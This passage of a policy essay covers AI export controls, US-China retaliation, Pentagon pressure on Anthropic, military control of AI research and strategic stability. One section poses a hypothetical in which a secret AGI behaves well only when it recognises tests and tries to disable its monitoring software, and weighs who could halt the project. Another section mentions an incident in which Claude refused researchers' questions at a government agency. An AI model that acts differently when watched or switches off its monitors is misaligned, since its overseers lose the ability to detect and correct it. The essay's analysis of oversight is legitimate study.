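Single companies or pairs of companies control several layers of the AI supply chain, according to oiip, whereas a country that needs oil can buy it from many others. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. American law reaches many of these companies through the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened that claim.

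China also controls some supply chokepoints. It produces 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines around nine-tenths of the rare earths used in strong magnets. These materials cost little compared with the products made from them, so a small loss of trade can stop a much larger business. In 2025 several carmakers halted production because they could not get magnets.

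Using a chokepoint tends to weaken it, because the countries affected look for other suppliers. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan invested in mines and refineries elsewhere, and its dependence on Chinese supplies fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. How fast this happens depends on the product. Other countries could recover gallium as a by-product of refining aluminium within a few years if they paid for the equipment, whereas the Dutch company ASML spent about two decades developing its most advanced chipmaking machines. The American chokepoint in chips is therefore likely to last longer, though Chinese companies now have a strong incentive to develop alternatives.

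### Restriction and retaliation since 2022

| Date | What happened | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Worry about China's military and its AI |
| July 2023 | China announces licences for exports of gallium and germanium | Probably the chip controls |
| October 2023 | The United States covers weaker chips and more countries | Ways round the first rules |
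| December 2024 | The United States adds 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, and China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers | For the Chinese ban, the new American rules |
| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths | Donald Trump's tariffs |
| September and October 2025 | The United States extends its blacklist to subsidiaries, and China tightens its rare earth controls | For the Chinese step, probably the American one |
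| November 2025 | Both sides suspend their latest measures | A truce between Trump and Xi Jinping |
| June 2026 | The United States cuts off foreigners from two Anthropic models | A security concern that officials did not explain |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Ways round the earlier rules, and pressure from Congress |

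Part of this growth came from American officials closing gaps in their own rules. After the first controls, Nvidia sold China chips with slower connections, which fell just outside the limits. The bureau then changed its measure of performance and extended its licensing to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The title plays on Sullivan's promise of a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies. Chinese companies next began renting chips in other countries, which led to the rule of November 2026. American officials went from regulating a product to regulating its destination, and then to regulating what foreigners do with machines they already own. Controls can expand in this way even if nobody sets out to divide the world into blocs.

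China's retaliation is clearest in December 2024. The United States issued new export controls and added to its blacklist on 2 December, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) records, and China's ban on critical mineral exports followed the next day. But AI policy did not start every round. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) connects the rare earth controls of April 2025, which did more damage, with Trump's tariffs on most of the world.

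By October 2025 China was also copying American methods. Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* that an American rule that took effect that September automatically blacklisted any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Ten days later, China claimed authority over foreign goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value, much as the United States does over foreign goods made with American technology. China also said it would review applications to use rare earths in advanced chips, or in AI with possible military uses, case by case.

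Both governments then suspended these measures for a year as part of a wider trade deal. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, since a matter of survival should not be so easy to bargain away. Either officials had overstated the danger, or they judged that an open-ended fight over minerals was worse. The audience seems to have accepted a return to ordinary bargaining quite readily.

The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic was closer to the textbook case. It told the company to block all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the order did not require a general shutdown, but that Anthropic suspended the models for every customer to make sure it complied. The company said officials had given no details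 of their concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

Officials had invoked security without explanation or debate. They hardly needed to persuade an audience, since Anthropic had to obey whether or not it believed them. The suspension was brief, and it is weak evidence of a race with China in particular, because the rule covered all foreigners, Canadians as well as Chinese citizens. It matters more as a precedent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as an escalation in the use of export controls, and companies abroad that rely on American models now know that they can lose them overnight.

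### The rule of November 2026 and Beijing's response

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent the best American chips, although they could not lawfully buy them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing power to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its 2023 rules had already forbidden this, which surprised many of the companies involved.

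The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, or from other countries on an American list, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is tiny next to the largest American data centres, but still enough for a substantial training run. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a slightly weaker version of the H100, which would be about five months on 750 of those chips.

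The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs American permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule therefore gives the United States what Farrell and Newman call a panopticon, a way to gather information, as well as a chokepoint, a way to deny access. A country that wants American chips has to let an American agency learn a good deal about its companies' clients.

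The rule is narrow in some respects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, on the grounds that these pose less of a threat. Ding and Dafoe's account supports that exemption, since better shopping recommendations do little for a rival's military. The bureau also reviews licence applications case by case rather than rejecting them automatically.

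The motives for the rule were mixed. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report from the day of the announcement, describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The department's press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Once politicians have accepted that chips are a matter of national security, officials who seem lax about them risk losing their influence or their jobs, whatever they privately think of the threat.

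The next day, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion". But two days later Xi gave Trump a warm welcome in Shenzhen, and on 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the extension runs only until 27 January 2027.

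By the start of December, China had not responded to a major new restriction with major retaliation. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests that Beijing held back because it thinks Trump is friendlier than the officials around him, and because reimposing rare earth controls would destroy the truce. China may also prefer to keep these controls, its strongest weapon, in reserve, since using them would push other countries to find new suppliers. It has given up little by waiting. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China still requires licences for these minerals and forbids sales for American military use.

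The pause may not last. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and Beijing said the next day that it reserved the right to respond. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, then said that Washington would tighten chip controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). The wider truce expires on 10 January.

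### Countries in between

The November rule now requires licences to export advanced American chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even when the customer has no ties to China, unless the customer is American-owned and meets reporting requirements. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The bureau has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers based in Israel, a close American partner, will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

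The rule is still milder for most countries than the one it replaced, the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials published in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some models. It would have exempted 18 close allies from many of its limits and capped chip sales to most other countries. Trump's officials never enforced it and have now formally abolished it. Somewhat oddly, the government removed this published rule on models five months after it had restricted two of them by letter.

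Governments in this position have reason to want AI of their own. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the investor Ian Hogarth predicted that as AI became more important, countries would support national champions, block foreign takeovers and restrict the movement of skilled people. He also wondered whether Britain should have let Google buy DeepMind, the London AI company, in 2014. Governments can pursue AI nationalism without claiming that survival is at stake, and much of it is ordinary industrial policy.

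Almost no country can be completely independent in AI. oiip thinks that countries other than the United States and China should aim for "managed dependency", which means choosing whom to depend on, spreading that dependence among several suppliers and bargaining over the terms. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) gives the example of Vietnam, which supports a domestic company and local-language models while working with foreign partners, and argues that talk of an arms race is "actively harmful" to such countries because it makes their choice look like one between two camps. But American officials can make that choice partly real by turning such talk into licensing conditions. A data centre in Malaysia that wants many Nvidia chips may have to turn away large Chinese customers, whether or not Malaysia's government sees AI development as a race.

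### What technological decoupling might cost

Economists have mostly studied the break-up of trade in general, or of trade in all advanced technology. Their estimates therefore show what could happen if AI restrictions spread, but are of little use for measuring what the restrictions have cost so far.

In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that many economies could lose around 5 per cent of their output. Their scenarios include less trade in high-technology goods, a shift of workers and capital into less productive industries, and a slower spread of ideas between countries. The slower spread of ideas matters because discoveries a country never hears about are harder to replace than missing parts, which it can usually buy elsewhere.

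A later IMF paper, *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), estimates the long-run cost of breaking up trade at 0.2 to 7 per cent of world output. World output is about $117 trillion a year, so this is roughly $230 billion to $8 trillion. The low figure assumes limited barriers and companies that easily find new suppliers, while the high figure assumes severe barriers and slow adjustment. If countries' technology sectors also decouple, some countries could lose 8 to 12 per cent of their output.

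Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers, in a 2022 study for the World Trade Organization (WTO), assumed that producers learn from the foreign goods they buy. When they modelled a world split into two blocs, some regions lost as much as 12 per cent of their welfare, and the poorest regions tended to lose most because they had the most left to learn. If that is right, countries with no part in the race could lose more from it, relative to their income, than the countries that are racing.

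These economic models rely on past trade and older technologies. The economic loss from losing access to AI will be larger than they predict if AI greatly speeds up growth, but it may be smaller if open AI models keep spreading across borders. The economic models also leave out any security a country gains from its restrictions, so they can't show whether decoupling is worthwhile overall.

Evidence from actual export controls points to noticeable costs, though they are tiny next to a loss of several per cent of world output. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in a 2024 paper that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in combined stock market value when their Chinese customers became subject to export controls, and that they did not replace those customers with new ones in friendlier countries. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after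 the government restricted one of its chips for China. The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion.

### How much damage AI policy does

The Bennett School essay argues that "the world economy has barely deglobalised at all". About two-thirds of trade in manufactured goods consists of components, and companies can't quickly replace specialised suppliers. This is good evidence against the claim that the open trading order has already collapsed. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments were even planning to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

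But total trade can hold steady while trading partners change. *Changing Global Linkages* (2024), by Gita Gopinath and colleagues at the IMF, found that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, trade between the American-leaning and Chinese-leaning blocs fell by about 12 per cent relative to trade within them. Countries outside both blocs, which the paper calls connectors, preserved some of the links between them. For instance, a Chinese company can ship parts to a factory in one of these countries, which then sells the finished goods to America. The November rule blocks this kind of arrangement for computing power. If American officials apply the same approach to other goods, total trade could start to fall as well.

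Trade in AI hardware has split further between the US and China than most trade. A halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 has led some Chinese companies to reconsider which chips they use to run their models, and Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times expect faster adoption of chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Global Times is state media and has an interest in presenting US export controls as a failure, but in the same report it acknowledges that China lacks the best chipmaking machines, and it quotes an expert who thinks the gap between the two countries' best models could last for some time. The controls can slow China down and still leave it with a separate industry that the US can no longer influence. Software still moves between the two countries, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them on American or Chinese chips.

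Tariffs and wars have probably done more harm to open trade than AI policy has. In April 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, and China's on American goods 125 per cent, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut most of Europe off from its main supplier of gas. AI policy is therefore at most one contributor to the break-up of open trade, and blaming the AI race for the full 7 per cent loss estimated by the IMF would badly overstate its effect.

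Its contribution may still be hard to reverse. Governments impose tariffs partly as bargaining tools, and can lower them in a day. With a security restriction, anybody who wants to lift it comes under suspicion, and companies that have built new factories to get round it won't tear them down when it ends. The truce of 2025 shows that governments can trade such measures away, but they have mostly suspended them for months at a time, which does little to reassure a company planning a factory that will take years to build. As with data centres in the security dilemma, each side's precautions also give the other a reason to take more.

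Some trade restrictions are clearly justified. A government that let its companies sell missile parts to a hostile army would be neglecting its duty. An open trading order can survive such restrictions. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports of military technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, while their trade with each other grew enormously. But the Soviet bloc traded little with the West. China is the world's largest exporter and the main trading partner of many countries, so the same policy applied to China affects far more people.

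Each restriction should be narrow enough for the danger it addresses. Exempting shopping recommendations was a reasonable attempt to leave harmless trade alone. The order to Anthropic was much cruder because it cut off allies and the company's own staff along with possible enemies. Nobody outside the government could judge whether the danger justified that. Some supporters of chip controls also argue that the controls give people more time to make AI safe, which would be a further benefit if true.

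World trade law has an exception that lets a country do what it considers necessary for its essential security in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that trade judges had no authority to rule on its national security. The WTO's appeals court has not been able to hear cases since 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that invokes security to protect an industry from competition therefore faces little legal risk, and other governments have to judge for themselves whether its security concern is real.

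## Military control of AI research

A government that cites security to decide whom an AI company may sell to can also cite it to decide what the company builds. People often call this the militarisation of AI, but the term also covers two more ordinary activities. Armed forces use AI, as American troops did with Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Developers also sell AI to armed forces on negotiated terms. Armed forces or security agencies control research only when they decide what researchers work on, who may do the work or who may hear about the results.

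An army can use AI very dangerously, for instance in nuclear command, without having any say in how developers train it. But selling AI to an army can lead to military control of research, because the army belongs to a government. A government can put pressure on a developer in ways an ordinary customer can't, by refusing security clearances, classifying documents or invoking emergency laws.

### Money and secrets

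In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for much of American AI research and mostly let scientists choose their own projects. In 1969 Congress restricted military research funding to projects with a direct military purpose. AI laboratories then had to justify their work by its usefulness to the armed forces, because nobody else was offering comparable sums.

Today's developers have sources of money other than the military. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to help fit AI into the department's work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, 65 times the maximum value of OpenAI's agreement with the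 Pentagon. The agreements brought the developers and the military closer together, but $200 million is too little to give the Pentagon much control over a frontier developer.

China's armed forces draw on civilian technology through a policy called military-civil fusion, which encourages companies, universities and the military to share research, people and equipment. Xi Jinping has chaired the commission that oversees it since 2017. American officials often say that the policy erases the line between Chinese companies and the army. In 2025 researchers at CSET examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI contracts that the Chinese military had awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups won many of the contracts, but most of the suppliers that won at least two were companies that reported no state ownership. The notices are good evidence that the military buys AI widely from civilian suppliers.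 They don't show that generals direct research at DeepSeek or Alibaba, although public notices would not reveal secret contracts. The military does control research at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces and built the Tianhe supercomputers.

Classification can affect research more than money does. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version made for national security agencies. Its monitoring software gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also has no direct view of what the military does with the model, so it might never find out if Claude began to behave strangely in classified use.

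That kind of secrecy covers the use of a finished model. If it also covered training methods and test results, security agencies would control an important part of the research. Outsiders can't rule this out, because the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in January that orders faster work on initiatives described only in classified annexes.

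### Who may work and publish

A June 2026 order barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using two of the company's models. The order did not dictate what Anthropic researched, but researchers can hardly study a model they can't use. A classified project would exclude many more researchers, because the United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and a large share of the world's best AI researchers come from China.

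American officials have tried to stop academics from publishing. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep secret an encryption device he wanted to patent. It withdrew the order after protests, and some academics later agreed to let the National Security Agency review their papers. The 1951 law behind the order is still in force. The government is not publicly known to have used it against a frontier AI developer, but people who receive such orders may not talk about them.

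Chinese officials restrict researchers too. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because the travellers might give away secrets. Since 2021 Chinese companies have had to report newly found flaws in their software to the industry ministry within two days, and researchers generally can't publish the details before a repair is available. Delaying publication helps keep criminals from exploiting unrepaired flaws. But in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares the companies' reports with the ministry of state security, whose hackers could exploit the flaws before they are repaired.

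### Pressure to lift restrictions

Companies sometimes drop their restrictions without a public demand from the government. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives cited a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead. The company also had defence contracts to gain.

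Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses", and under the January strategy, officials were to put similar language into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and that surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind.

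On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to back down on its AI safeguards. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which Joe Biden had used to obtain safety test results. A senior official said the second threat was meant to make Anthropic adapt its model to the military's needs without any safeguards, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

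In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes two demands the government might make under the Act. The first is for the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, which would be a dispute over terms of sale. The second is for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove safeguards learned in training, which would mean officials were directing research. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording arguably favours the government on the first demand. The second would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the law doesn't clearly let a president force companies to create new products.

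Hegseth never carried out this threat. When Anthropic refused, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. That ban could do Anthropic far more harm than losing a $200 million contract, since many large companies sell to the military. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

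Two courts have since disagreed about what Hegseth did. In August a judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and blocked the general ban on dealing with the company. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company it called a danger. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that a different law let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, even if the company meant no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was probably a 2025 incident at the government's public health agency, which the San Francisco judge said was using the ordinary commercial Claude.

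The appeals court majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A developer that wants military contracts therefore has a reason to train its models to refuse less, even if no official orders it to. The ruling may not last, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, though the government has asked the court to refuse, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

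It is unclear how much rivalry with China contributed to the pressure on Anthropic. The January strategy describes military AI as an arms race. But Trump and Hegseth mostly complained that a private company was telling the military how to fight, and they might have objected even without a foreign rival. Competition between developers added to the pressure, since Hegseth could tell Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

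Chinese companies are less able to refuse the military. A 2017 law requires them to support state intelligence work, and no large Chinese developer has publicly fought the army in court over the army's use of a model. The companies may be willing to cooperate, or they may know they would lose.

### Towards a single state project

Neither country is known to have put its AGI research into one state project. The closest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directs the Energy Department to connect government supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train AI models for science. The department also builds America's nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon plans to use the platform.

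Civilians run the Genesis Mission, which mainly applies AI to fields such as energy and materials. It is much less ambitious than the crash programme for AGI that a congressional commission recommended in 2024, but it gives the government computing power, data and rules for vetting outside researchers, all of which a state AGI project would need.

The "Super Intelligence Force" is less military than its name suggests. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its members include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and the heads of the consumer protection and personnel agencies, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, and that it will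 not operate as a research laboratory. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

None of this amounts to military control, but Trump has asked an intelligence chief to advise him on the government's role in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". The report is due around the start of February 2027. Recommending a single project would go against the Pentagon's January strategy, in which the Pentagon prefers competition between small teams to central planning.

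### What secrecy does to safety and power

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input. Secrecy would exclude people who might notice mistakes, and the race would rush those who remained. Whoever controlled the superintelligence would also gain enormous power at home.

The Manhattan Project gives some support to the worry about mistakes. The army didn't tell workers at its uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, what they were making, and this secrecy also hid a hazard from them. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, found that they were handling uranium in ways that could become dangerous as it grew purer. The officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. Los Alamos then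 sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain the danger to the plant's engineers, which required an exception to the secrecy rules, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

Dangerous work can be done carefully in secret. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s, keeps their designs secret and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for three decades, chose its officers himself and could overrule commanders on reactor safety. The Soviet navy, which was at least as secretive, had several deadly reactor accidents. The difference suggests a secret programme can be safe if it has a strong safety authority. But the US Navy had years to learn how reactors behave, and the builders of the first superintelligence might not have that much time to learn how it behaves.

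The Pentagon's January strategy illustrates the danger of haste. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means making an AI system do what people intend, although officials also use the word for agreement between offices. The strategy treats testing and certification rules as possible "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also calls for suppliers to deliver new models to the military within 30 days of their public release. These instructions concern using AI rather than building superintelligence. Because the Pentagon published them, they suggest that haste comes mainly from the belief in a race, though secrecy makes it worse by leaving fewer people to object.

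A president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would today need thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and many would refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, he would need only the few people who controlled the systems. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that such systems would need principles that override their operators' instructions, for the same reason that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

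The Anthropic dispute shows how difficult that would be. A model that refuses to help with a coup might also refuse to help during a legitimate rescue, and the appeals court's majority took that danger seriously. Somebody would have to decide in advance which orders a model should reject and then test whether it rejects them, and a race leaves little time for this work.

A company with the same system might be no safer, since voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. Dario Amodei himself accepts that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. These are good reasons for elected governments to set the rules, but weaker reasons to let the military set them alone. Rozenshtein points out that Congress has not passed substantive rules for military AI, so a promise of "lawful" use leaves much to the executive.

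In China, a state project would strengthen a leadership that already has few limits on its power. Xi has removed many of his generals in recent years, so he might not want the army to control a system it could use against him.

### A flaw found weeks before the finish

Suppose an American laboratory is building an AGI in secret. One of its researchers discovers that the system behaves well in tests only because it recognises them. When she disguises the tests, it tries to switch off the software that monitors it. Fixing this would take three months, but intelligence analysts expect a Chinese laboratory to finish its own AGI in five weeks.

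| Who | Would they learn of the flaw? | Could they stop the project in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher and her team | Yes | No |
| The project's director | Yes, if her managers pass it on | Yes, but the director answers for delays |
| The defence secretary and the president | Only if somebody below tells them | Yes |
| Congress | A few senior members at most | Probably not, since its main power is over next year's money |
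| Judges | Only if somebody sues | Very unlikely |
| Other American developers | No | No, though they could check their own systems |
| The Chinese laboratory | No | It could stop only its own work |

Most of the people who would know about the flaw have a reason to hurry. The researcher could lawfully complain to an inspector general, who might take the matter to Congress, but this could easily take more than five weeks. If she told a newspaper, she could go to prison. Even senior officials may not know enough to ask about the flaw. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president, less than four months before he used it.

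Not telling the Chinese laboratory about the flaw may be the most dangerous part. If the laboratory used similar methods, its system could have the same flaw, and a warning might persuade it to stop too. But a warning would also reveal how close the Americans were. The five-week estimate might be as wrong as the forecasts of Soviet missiles were, and nobody outside the project could challenge it.

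More people would probably hear about the flaw if a company had found it. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their pauses in 2026, and an employee who resigned and spoke out would be more likely to face a lawsuit than prison. But a chief executive could also hide the finding, and could not make other companies stop. A president could halt a single state project with one order and speak to Xi privately, but would be less likely to learn of the flaw than if a company had found it.

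The government could reduce this problem by giving somebody outside the project the power to stop it. For decades a safety officer at Cape Canaveral could destroy an off-course rocket without asking the team that launched it. An AI laboratory could have an officer with similar powers and a duty to tell the president about serious flaws. The job would be harder, because radar shows when a rocket has gone off course, while experts might argue for weeks about what an AI system's behaviour means.

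### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should build superintelligence through a government-led project with its allies. He thinks private companies can't protect such a system from China. A government can vet staff thoroughly, keep computers off the internet and use its intelligence agencies to watch for attempted theft. If a rival could otherwise copy the finished model, these measures might preserve the extra months that safety work needs.

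Even governments lose secrets, as when Soviet spies got important information out of the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman add that constant surveillance might keep talented people away. Good security would probably only delay theft, but the delay could still be valuable.

A single project could also end the race between American companies, which the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests would make AGI safer. The project's director could spend three months on safety without fearing that a rival American company would release a model first. But pooling the country's chips and researchers might also speed up the project and frighten the Chinese government into starting its own project. And if the only team misunderstood how to control its system, no independent team would be working on a different approach.

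The argument about treaties depends on how separate an AI project would be from the ordinary economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. In their view, civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors couldn't tell them apart without seeing a country's commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to be separate from the ordinary economy, as weapons programmes were in past cases where inspections worked.

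Whether military control would make AI research easier to limit by treaty depends on how separate the military project is from commercial companies. A treaty could more easily limit one laboratory with its own buildings, staff and chips than a dozen companies whose machines also serve customers. But the military currently gets AI through contracts with companies that also serve the public. A project that grew out of those contracts would have no clear boundary, and inspectors would still have to examine the companies.

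## Power shifts, preventive attack and deterrence

A rival would probably fear a secret military project to build AGI more than a company that sells its products openly. How dangerous that fear is depends on strategic stability, which means that no state gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by rushing to build new arms (arms race stability). A state can have reason to do one without having reason to do the other.

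Suppose two hostile states each keep 100 missiles in silos, each knows where the other's silos are, and a warhead destroys its target 80 per cent of the time. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all 100 destroys about 80 enemy missiles and has none left, while its enemy still has 20. If each missile carries ten warheads, the state can fire 20 missiles, aim two warheads at every silo and expect to destroy about 96, with 80 missiles in reserve. With ten warheads per missile, each side therefore has a reason to fire first in a crisis and knows that the other does too. Missiles on submarines make a crisis safer because they are hard for an enemy to find and destroy.

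Arms race stability concerns whether governments have a reason to build more weapons when there is no crisis. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because one side's defences would have given the other a reason to build more missiles. A race to AGI lacks this kind of stability almost by definition, since each side believes it would gain by building first. It is harder to say whether the race would also give anyone a reason to attack.

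### Why a promise may not prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason states fail to reach such a bargain is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. A state that expects to decline may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power explain several other kinds of war.

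A simplified calculation shows when a declining state would attack. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. The state's chance of winning a war is *p* now and *p′* later, war costs it *c*, and *d* is the weight it puts on the future, between 0 and 1. Attacking now is worth *p* − *c*. If the state waits, the best it can hope for is to get everything today, which is worth 1 − *d*, and after that only what it could get by fighting from its weaker position. It therefore attacks if

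*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *p′* − *c*).

Here are three cases in which *d* is 0.9 and the state would win a war today 60 per cent of the time:

| Case | *p′* | *c* | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden decline, cheap war | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Attack |
| Sudden decline, costly war | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Wait |
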